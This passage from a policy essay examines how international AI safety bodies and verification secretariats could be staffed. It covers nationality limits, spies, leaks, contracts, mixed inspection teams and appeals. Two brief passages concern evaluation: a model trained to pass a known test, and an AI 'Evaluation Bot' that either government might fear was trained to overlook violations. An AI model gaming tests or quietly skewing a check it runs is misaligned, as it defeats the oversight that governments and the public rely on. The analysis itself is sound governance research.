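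Experts could apply without a government's nomination. According to the United Nations, an open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General chose 40 candidates, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and the General Assembly appointed them. A home state could still have pressed its nationals to apply or to stay away, but it had no formal right to approve them.

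No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not join. The affiliation limit is useful in AI, where one company or university could otherwise supply several members of different nationalities. The nationality limit does less to restrain the great powers as a group, since nationals of the five permanent members of the Security Council could still fill a quarter of the seats.

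Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not specify which interests disqualify a candidate, require anyone to publish the disclosures, or bar government employees. A ministry scientist could therefore sit on the panel in a personal capacity while the ministry decided on her next promotion, which was Hammarskjöld's worry about seconded officials.

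The Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reported that China, Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and did not single out any member. The United States had not given up on all UN posts. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the Assembly appointed an American to the UN's oversight unit without a vote at the same meeting.

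Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said that he had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised a potential conflict of interest. Disclosure could not settle the matter, because Ukraine already knew of the link and thought it should count against him. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against him without voting against the other 39. A vote on each name would have given governments more say over individuals, but would also have let a majority reject scientists for their nationality.

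Britain urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish these procedures. Published procedures would help outsiders check the panel's work without having to judge anyone's motives.

The panel's secretariat consists of UN staff, to whom Article 100 applies. Amandeep Gill, the Under-Secretary-General for digital technologies, coordinates it with people from his own office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The United Nations says these staff do not direct the scientific work and the panel's findings need no UN approval. The staff may give "substantive support" when the panel asks for it. The panel's members have other jobs and must produce a report every year, so whoever prepares their background papers could considerably influence what they read.

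The resolution provided no new money for the secretariat. It told the Secretary-General to use existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to contribute, on condition that their contributions are made public. An AI developer could therefore help pay for the body that assesses the risks of its products.

The members serve until February 2029, but the Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027. A government that dislikes the first reports could therefore seek changes while the members who wrote those reports are still serving.

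### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report came out of a summit Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair the report. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

Bengio has much more power over the text than a UN official normally has over a document that governments have requested. Under the rules for the first edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the report's scope, content and wording. An advisory panel of government nominees comments on drafts. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Governments therefore lack the veto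 that each member of Khrushchev's troika would have had.

About half of the advisers whom countries had nominated by July 2025 worked for ministries or government agencies, according to the list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Commerce Department, and the Chinese nominee was Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a state institution. Their job titles alone don't show how closely they followed their governments' wishes, though this matters less for people who only give advice than it would for inspectors.

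The United States did not back the second edition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list China, but not the United States, among the countries with nominees on the advisory panel. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology still helped write the edition, as did one from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing were among its senior advisers. The project lost an official adviser and some political weight when the United States withdrew, but American scientists could continue because they did not represent their government.

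The report's secretariat is less international than its writers. The second edition lists nine secretariat members from the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat recruits writers, advises the chair on whom to choose, collects the advisers' comments and coordinates the edits. A British civil servant doing this work has no duty like the one in Article 100 to be independent of the British government.

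There is no sign that the British staff have slanted the report, and the writers had full discretion over its content. The UK government (2025) said it had agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a suitable long-term home. But a distrustful reader in Beijing could point out that one government had commissioned the report, housed most of the secretariat and owned the copyright.

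In March 2026 the members of the UN panel elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio's role in leading both of the main international assessments of AI risks should help them avoid duplicating work, but it also means that governments looking for a second opinion will find the same person leading both.

### The network of national institutes

In May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The signatories of the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) included the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not China. A network of AI safety institutes followed that November, and in December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

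The network links national bodies and does not employ staff as the United Nations does. Each institute hires and pays its own people and decides how long they stay. Those who take part in a joint test do so for their institute. They resemble the experts whom governments lent to UNSCOM, except that they never leave their national employer.

These institutes also have better access to confidential material than the other bodies covered here. The British and American institutes have tested models before release under agreements with the companies that made them. A company may trust an institute governed by its own country's laws more readily than an international staff. But China is outside the network, so it has no nationals there to check what an American or British tester reports.

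### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the only one of the four designed to be a full intergovernmental organisation with its own secretariat. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries had joined by early August. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37. They include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Iran, but not the United States or any member of the European Union.

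WAICO will mainly spread AI skills and technology, match countries that need AI services with suppliers, and align national standards. Its agreement also mentions AI risks, but limits the organisation to civilian uses. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes a decision-making Council of all the member states and a Secretariat. He does not mention any rule on how the Secretariat will choose its staff or whether they may take instructions from their home governments.

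The agreement's reference to the UN Charter does not bar WAICO's staff from taking instructions from governments. China's foreign ministry says that WAICO follows the Charter's purposes, which are in Article 1 and concern peace and cooperation between states. The rule that bars UN staff from taking such instructions is in Article 100. WAICO will need its own rule if its staff are to have the same duty.

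The Council may therefore have to decide the matter. It acts by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could pass a decision among the 29 original signatories, but the figure should be 14 if the minimum of 20 attend and all of them vote. He is right, though, that a small group could make important decisions early, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two states could then form a quorum and adopt staff rules before most of the others had joined.

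Members' annual dues will follow the scale that the Universal Postal Union uses, and may be adjusted for a member's level of development and ability to pay. WAICO can also earn income from projects. It may accept gifts of money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the gift does not distort the organisation's purposes. Large gifts could let a donor influence which posts exist, as China already influences projects through its UN trust fund.

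WAICO's headquarters will be in Shanghai, so Chinese staff will work under their home state's police and courts, much as Americans at the United Nations did during the loyalty investigations. Foreign staff will need Chinese visas unless WAICO and China agree otherwise. An agreement on immunities would help both groups, but it would be hard to enforce against China, which hosts the organisation and did most to create it.

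### How Washington and Beijing restrict their AI specialists

Both the United States and China restrict what specialists may share and where they may work. A body that examined unreleased models or the computers that train them would have to deal with these restrictions, while panels that review published papers can largely ignore national secrecy rules.

If someone in the United States gives a foreign national access to controlled technology, even in conversation, the US Commerce Department treats this as an export to that person's country. Published research is exempt, but an American who showed a Chinese colleague a controlled technical file could need an export licence, even if both worked for the same international organisation.

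Washington has also restricted the work its own people do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for American citizens and permanent residents who helped certain Chinese plants make advanced chips. In January 2025 it issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, of the most advanced closed AI models. It announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule. American specialists with security clearances must also report private trips abroad and keep classified information secret after they leave their jobs.

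US entry restrictions could keep Chinese specialists out of an AI body based in the United States. A presidential proclamation of May 2020 suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military use of civilian technology. It exempted people whose travel is protected by the UN's headquarters agreement with the United States. Staff of a new AI organisation outside the UN might not have that protection.

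China's restrictions on travel are partly informal. Early in 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that these experts might reveal confidential information, or that the US government might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. Those who still went had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, what they had done and whom they had met. The Information reported soon afterwards that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports.

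China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, requires people whose work involves such secrets to get approval before going abroad, and some restrictions continue for a period after they leave the job. A Chinese engineer who had worked on a classified system might therefore be unable to join an international secretariat for some time, even if it offered her a job.

China also controls exports of some AI technology. In August 2020 it began requiring export licences for several AI techniques, including personalised recommendations based on data analysis. Its technology export regulations cover technical services as well as sales and patent licences.

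A Chinese specialist at an international organisation might therefore need permission to explain a restricted technique to American colleagues. Both governments have a legitimate interest in protecting dangerous or valuable technology. But a government could use the same licence requirement to protect a secret or to stop an unwelcome inquiry, and an international body, like other outsiders, might be unable to tell which.

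### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI with four principles. One is that independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The others concern human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, and public benefit. Britain hopes to agree the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China.

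Burnham's announcement does not mention staffing, so it is unclear who would choose and pay the experts, whether they would come from governments or private firms, and whether a state could refuse an expert because of their nationality. He offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, whose staff work for the British government. The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

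Washington may resist any version that gives an international body real authority. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opposed international bodies creating rules for AI. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the White House fears rivals such as Russia and China could shape them, though its headline suggests some room for cooperation on specific harms. The American government might accept checks by its own institute more readily than by an international staff, but Beijing would then have to trust American officials to report on American companies.

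## Staffing rules for an AI safety secretariat

A secretariat that checked both American and Chinese AI developers would have to employ people whom one government or the other distrusted. The two governments have so far discussed something more modest. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system needs few shared employees. Inspecting data centres and testing unreleased models would take many more, and those employees would see secrets that both countries guard closely.

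### What could go wrong

Staffing rules for an inspecting body would have to deal with at least five dangers:

- An inspector could make a biased finding, for example by reporting that a company from home had stayed within an agreed limit on training when it had not.
- An inspector could leak secrets, such as a model's weights or the weak points in a company's security.
- A home state could coerce an honest employee by threatening a career, a pension or a relative.
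- A state could recall its nationals all at once and stop an inspection halfway.
- A government could falsely accuse an inspector of spying, either by mistake or to remove someone who was finding too much.

A leak does the most lasting damage, because nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights and the thief can start using it at once. Another team can correct a biased finding by repeating the test. A secretariat might therefore sensibly accept a slightly greater risk of bias to reduce the risk of leaks. It would often face that choice, because the usual way to reduce bias is to show the evidence to more people, which makes leaks more likely.

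### Staff in the published proposals

People who draft AI treaties have described in detail what a new body should inspect, but have written much less about who should work for it. One of the fullest texts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much more capable than humans. Under this draft, an Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, oversees a Coalition Technical Body. The Council appoints the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall the Director-General.

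The inspectors with the most power would openly represent the two governments. A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either could refuse. The draft bans larger runs. The two governments would also interview AI researchers and provide auditors to work inside high-risk organisations. The Technical Body would pass everything it learned to both governments.

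*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same work to an international agency. The agency has a Technical Secretariat modelled on the OPCW's, and its own officials would carry out the interviews and audits. In both drafts, the inspected state and the state that requested a surprise inspection must each approve the team, so either could reject individual inspectors.

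Neither draft settles how the permanent staff would keep their independence. Scher and colleagues' articles on the Technical Body and its inspections set no rules on employees' nationality, oaths, pay or appeals against dismissal. The book's article on the Technical Secretariat fixes the Director-General's term and lists departments, but omits the same rules. The omission matters more in the book's version because its officials would have to be independent, while national inspectors openly represent their governments and need no oath to serve them. Both drafts leave many details to later annexes, which could supply the missing rules.

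Some other proposals rely on existing government employees. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes a treaty that would pause AI development when AI safety institutes find the risks unacceptable. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore, suggests an agency that would build on the existing network of institutes. But the institutes' staff would answer to their own governments just when a pause would hurt those governments most.

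Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a workable pact between the two countries needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust. Clear warning signs would leave less to an official's judgment, though someone would still have to decide whether one had appeared.

A short deadline could also limit the choice of staff. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal for the United States and China to start negotiating immediately and set up an agency by 2028. An agency created that quickly would probably have to borrow its first inspectors from governments, as UNSCOM did, because it would have no time to train its own.

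### Four ways to staff the secretariat

The secretariat could employ independent career officials, balanced numbers of officials who openly represent their own states, or only people from third countries. It could also keep a very small staff and rely on technical measurement.

| Design | Biased finding | Leak | Coercion | Recall | False accusation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career officials | Possible and hard to detect | Possible | Serious for anyone with family at home | No legal basis, but threats may work | Could end a career |
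| Balanced national officials | Expected from both sides | Built into the job | Unnecessary, as they take orders openly | Easy for either state | Likely to cause expulsions on both sides |
| Third-country nationals | Less likely to favour either power | Possible if a power recruits them | The two powers have less hold | Only their own states could try | Could exclude scarce experts |
| Small technical staff | Depends on who designs the tests | Few people, each with wide access | Few targets, each valuable | One departure could halt work | Hard to replace the accused |

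A secretariat with a career staff, on the model of the League of Nations and the United Nations, would hire Americans, Chinese and others directly and accept nobody on secondment, so no inspector would depend on a ministry for their next job. But each government would have to believe that a rival's nationals put the organisation first, and Western governments did not believe this of Wang Binying despite her long career at WIPO. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists American and allied fears of Chinese espionage among the reasons an international AI agency might consist of American allies and exclude China. Its members would find it easier to agree on staff, but the agency could not inspect Chinese developers.

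Balanced national teams avoid the problem of belief, because each government relies on its own people. Arms control is a good precedent. Scher and colleagues point out that American and Soviet missile treaties made each side responsible for checking the other, and that one of them, START I, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

The comparison is weaker for secrets. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but an inspector who reads training code to check whether a run is lawful also learns how to repeat it. A Chinese inspector who described an American company's code to Beijing would be doing the job. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors review data only under supervision, log their access and forbid them to take storage devices away. These precautions make it harder to copy a model's weights but cannot stop an inspector from remembering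 a clever algorithm.

Joint approval also gives each government a veto, much like the one in Khrushchev's troika. Whether the veto does harm depends on what it blocks. In the test-ban talks of 1961, it would have blocked inspections. Under Scher and colleagues' rule for training runs, it would block the run, which suits an agreement meant to hold AI back, although a government could block a rival's harmless project to win a concession elsewhere. Their rule for surprise inspections requires the agreement of the whole Council, so the United States or China could refuse an inspection of its own territory. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires only a majority of a 15-member council.

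Other countries would also have little reason to believe a finding by American and Chinese officials that suited both governments. A staff drawn only from third countries might reassure them more, since neither Washington nor Beijing could arrest a Brazilian inspector on home leave. However, most leading AI development takes place in the United States and China, so this design would exclude much of the available expertise. Many of the remaining specialists have studied or worked in one of the two countries.

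People from third countries are not necessarily neutral either. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported in 1985 that the KGB controlled agents of other nationalities at the United Nations. Soviet officials also had third-country colleagues sound out delegations about Soviet proposals, so that nobody would connect the ideas with Moscow. When a KGB officer in a senior political post went home for a year, a Spaniard who did manual work under Soviet supervision filled in.

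A staff drawn only from third countries would still depend on the great powers for information. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and an international agency with its own spies would create new risks for states. The staff would therefore receive American and Chinese tips about each other without having anyone from either country, and perhaps with few people able to judge the tips.

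Technical measurement could reduce the number of people who see secret information. Scher and colleagues suggest tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms inside the chips, and reruns of computing jobs to check what a company has declared. A power meter's reading does not depend on the nationality of the engineer who reads it. Shih, Song and colleagues group the possible methods into three kinds in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and caution that their maturity varies. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that secure mechanisms inside chips were two to five years away. Until then, they wrote, inspectors would probably have to stay on site unless the chips were switched off.

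Even with perfect instruments, people would still choose what to measure, install the devices and interpret odd readings. Beijing might distrust a monitoring device built into an American-designed chip. In a staff of ten engineers, there are few people who might notice that a colleague has altered a sensor.

Under League policy, the Secretariat was to prepare decisions without suggesting what they ought to be. Hammarskjöld explained that a purely technical civil service of this kind needs a higher political authority that can always take the political decisions. A council on which the United States and China must agree might be unable to decide, and an engineer's interpretation of a reading could then become the decision.

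A secretariat could use different designs for different jobs. Instruments could count chips and measure their use, and career officials from many countries, including the United States and China, could judge the results. American and Chinese observers could watch the process without receiving the other side's code. This would reassure each government less than Scher and colleagues' national inspectors would, but it would also reveal less of each side's technology to its rival.

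### Hiring without government clearance

If governments had no right of clearance, the secretariat would choose its own staff and treat a government's comments on a candidate as information to check. No state could then fill its share of the posts with people it had already briefed. Most governments favoured this arrangement in 1945. However, it would leave the secretariat without governments' files on suspected spies.

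For AI specialists, such a rule would need support from national law. American export controls and Chinese secrecy rules would leave each government with a veto unless the founding treaty permitted staff to travel and to discuss controlled technology at work, which both governments would find hard to grant.

The secretariat would also have to look for spies itself, which is harder when there are few of them. Suppose it runs a check on 1,000 employees that flags 80 per cent of those who secretly work for a government and wrongly flags 10 per cent of everyone else (both rates are invented).

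| | If a quarter are agents | If 2 per cent are agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents among the 1,000 | 250 | 20 |
| Agents flagged | 200 | 16 |
| Other employees wrongly flagged | 75 | 98 |
| Share of those flagged who are agents | 73 per cent | 14 per cent |
| Agents missed | 50 | 4 |

The check is equally accurate in both cases. But when only 2 per cent of employees are agents, about six of every seven people flagged would be innocent, because even a small error rate produces many false alarms among so many loyal staff.

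The United States estimated that a quarter of the Soviet nationals in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. The share would presumably be smaller in a body that hired people directly, though nobody knows how much smaller. The better a secretariat's hiring rules, the less it should trust a positive result from a check for intelligence officers, because a larger share of the positive results would be false.

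A second, independent check on the people already flagged would help. In the 2 per cent case, it would leave about 13 agents and 10 innocent people flagged, so about 57 per cent of those still flagged would be agents. But the two checks together would miss 36 per cent of the agents, compared with 20 per cent for one check. If both checks used the same government's files, they would also tend to repeat the same mistakes.

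A positive result could justify further inquiry or temporarily moving someone off a sensitive file, but it would be poor grounds for dismissal. The secretariat should also check everyone in similar work, because if it checked only its Chinese employees, all the false accusations would fall on them.

### Contracts and recalls

A long, non-renewable contract would leave an inspector with less to gain by pleasing anyone. An inspector appointed for ten years, for example, would have no second term to lose by reporting a violation. The ILO tribunal used similar reasoning in the Bustani case.

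The Director-General proposed by Scher and colleagues would have less protection. Because the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block a second term. A Director-General who needs the approval of both might be fairer, but could also be reluctant to find against either. A single, longer term would remove this pressure. Recall would also require consensus, so neither government could remove the Director-General alone, but the draft does not limit the grounds on which both could do so together.

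Limiting how long staff can serve would deprive the secretariat of expertise, as it does the OPCW. But knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, so regularly bringing in new people would have some advantages. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) stresses that the governing bodies need strong technical expertise to keep track of breakthroughs. Inspectors on ten-year contracts would need regular training, some of it probably from the companies they inspected.

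The limit would have to cover temporary staff too. According to the Senate committee's report, Gely Dneprovsky, the Soviet head of personnel at the UN in Geneva, hired people locally on temporary contracts without approval from New York. He put Soviet nationals or their allies into important jobs this way, so that they could later apply as internal candidates.

Direct employment would also weaken a state's power to recall its nationals. Under the UN tribunal's rulings, the home state would have no right to end the appointment of an inspector who was not on secondment, but it could still threaten that person. The secretariat could prepare for a mass departure by training a deputy of another nationality for every important job. This would be expensive and would give a second person access to each set of secrets.

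### Pay, and life after service

The Soviet salary deductions showed how a government can control an official through pay. An AI secretariat could pay salaries only into accounts in the employee's own name, forbid payments in either direction between employees and governments, and have an outside auditor check compliance. The auditor could catch regular transfers, though not cash handed over in an embassy. All staff would lose some privacy, including the great majority who had done nothing wrong.

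The audit should include companies as well as governments. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that AI developers might capture an institution meant to regulate them. An inspector who held shares in an American developer could favour it without any wish to help the United States. Staff would therefore have to sell such shares, and the secretariat would have to pay enough to attract people who could earn far more at AI companies.

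Good pay during service does not protect an inspector who is afraid to go home afterwards. The organisation could promise a pension that no government can take away, and the host country could let former staff and their families stay. The secretariat might also pay staff for a year or two after they leave while barring them from working for governments or AI companies, so that neither could reward a favour with an immediate job.

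Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for offering residence. A 1949 law let up to 100 defectors a year settle in the United States with their immediate families, and a 1992 law provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Both laws served American interests, and Beijing would probably regard a similar American offer to Chinese inspectors as recruitment. An offer from a third country would look less like a bribe, but neither offer would protect parents or siblings who stayed in China.

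The draft agreement also obliges states to offer asylum to people who report violations. An inspector who exposed a violation by their home state might qualify. An inspector who angered their home state by clearing a rival's company probably would not, because they would have no violation to report. Any right of residence for inspectors should therefore not depend on what they find.

### Mixed teams and majority votes

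Mixed teams protect findings much better than they protect secrets. Suppose, again with invented rates, that five inspectors come from five states and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of obeying the home state. The chance that none does is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent. The chance that a majority, three or more, do is only 0.9 per cent.

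If the team decides by majority, a disloyal inspector will usually lose the vote, but one is enough to leak a secret. If the team had to be unanimous, one disloyal inspector could also block a finding, so the risk to findings would rise from 0.9 to 41 per cent.

The figures change if inspectors share a home state. In the table below, that state still has a 10 per cent chance of getting its nationals on the team to obey, but either all of them obey or none do.

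| Team of five | At least one obeys a home state | A majority obeys |
|---|---|---|
| All from different states | 41 per cent | 0.9 per cent |
| Two from the same state | 34 per cent | 2.8 per cent |
| Three from the same state | 27 per cent | 10 per cent |

When two inspectors share a home state, fewer governments might give an order, so the risk of a leak falls a little. But the risk of a disloyal majority triples, because the pair needs only one more vote, and three compatriots would need no other votes. A secretariat that relies on votes should therefore limit each state to one inspector per team.

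Expanding the team to ten inspectors from ten states would lower the chance of a disloyal majority to about one in 7,000, but raise the chance of at least one disloyal inspector to 65 per cent.

Real inspectors might not act independently of each other even if they came from different states. One rich government could bribe several of them, or they could share a prejudice. But three inspectors who obeyed three rival states would rarely want the same false finding.

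### Published methods and dissents

If the secretariat published its methods, outside scientists could check a finding without judging the inspectors' motives. They could also check whether the team had treated an American company and a Chinese one alike. But a company that knew a test in advance could train its model to pass it, so the secretariat could publish the general procedure beforehand and keep the specific questions secret until it had finished using them. Some tests, such as those that measure whether a model can help someone make weapons, might be too dangerous to publish at all.

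Published dissents would show when a team had disagreed and why, but signed dissents could endanger inspectors. If a team found against a Chinese company and its Chinese member did not dissent, Beijing would know how its national had voted. The secretariat could publish the reasons without names, but with only five people on a team, readers might guess who had dissented.

Anonymity would also make bias harder to measure than it is among judges at the International Court of Justice, whose votes researchers can usually see. The secretariat could keep a sealed record of votes and release it many years later, or let an outside auditor study it and publish only totals. Either approach would protect inspectors reasonably well, as long as their governments could not obtain the record.

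### Access to secrets

Limiting access is the most direct protection against leaks. In the invented example of five inspectors, the chance that a disloyal one sees a model's weights falls from 41 to 19 per cent if only two have access. But the other three would then vote on evidence they had not seen, so a majority vote would mean much less.

Logs and compartments would also help investigators find the source of a leak. Without them, a secretariat may not know what it has lost. The Senate committee reported that the KGB could read some of the United Nations' coded cables and sent copies of some to Moscow. But with compartments, as at the OPCW, staff may fail to connect the evidence because they see only part of it.

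Under Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, inspectors may pass the Council only what is relevant to the agreement, but the Technical Body must give the United States and China everything it receives. A secret would therefore be safe from the rival government only if the inspectors left it out of their reports. This disclosure rule prevents the staff from hiding evidence from either power, and Scher and colleagues plainly put that ahead of secrecy between the two.

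Software might let a team check a model without seeing its secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an "Evaluation Bot", an AI system that would examine sensitive data and release only a result safe to share. Five inspectors could then vote on the result without seeing the weights. The two governments would still have to agree on who built the system, and each might fear that the other had trained it to overlook something. They could each supply a system and compare the answers, but if the answers differed, somebody would probably have to look at the data.

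### Appeals to a tribunal

A right of appeal would protect inspectors from managers who gave in to a government or believed a false accusation. International staff have long had this right, with mixed results. Rosescu won his appeal and Yakimetz lost his. A new tribunal's rules could prevent a repeat of the Yakimetz judgment by requiring the secretariat to give its reasons at the time of its decision and prove them if challenged. This would slow down dismissals, including those of people who really were passing on secrets.

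During a case, the secretariat could suspend the employee's access to secret files but keep paying the salary. The tribunal should also be able to order reinstatement, because a government that wanted an inspector out might be happy for the organisation to pay compensation instead. An inspector who won could return to the staff, but perhaps not work in a state that still refused them entry.

Secret evidence would cause the most trouble, because a government that accused an inspector of spying would often refuse to reveal its source. The tribunal could appoint a lawyer to read the file and argue for the inspector, but the lawyer could not discuss its contents with the inspector. This is better than relying on the government's word, though the lawyer could not ask the inspector for an innocent explanation of a particular meeting or payment. The judges should disregard the accusation if the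 government would not show the file even to them, and the secretariat should protect itself by strictly limiting what any one inspector could see.
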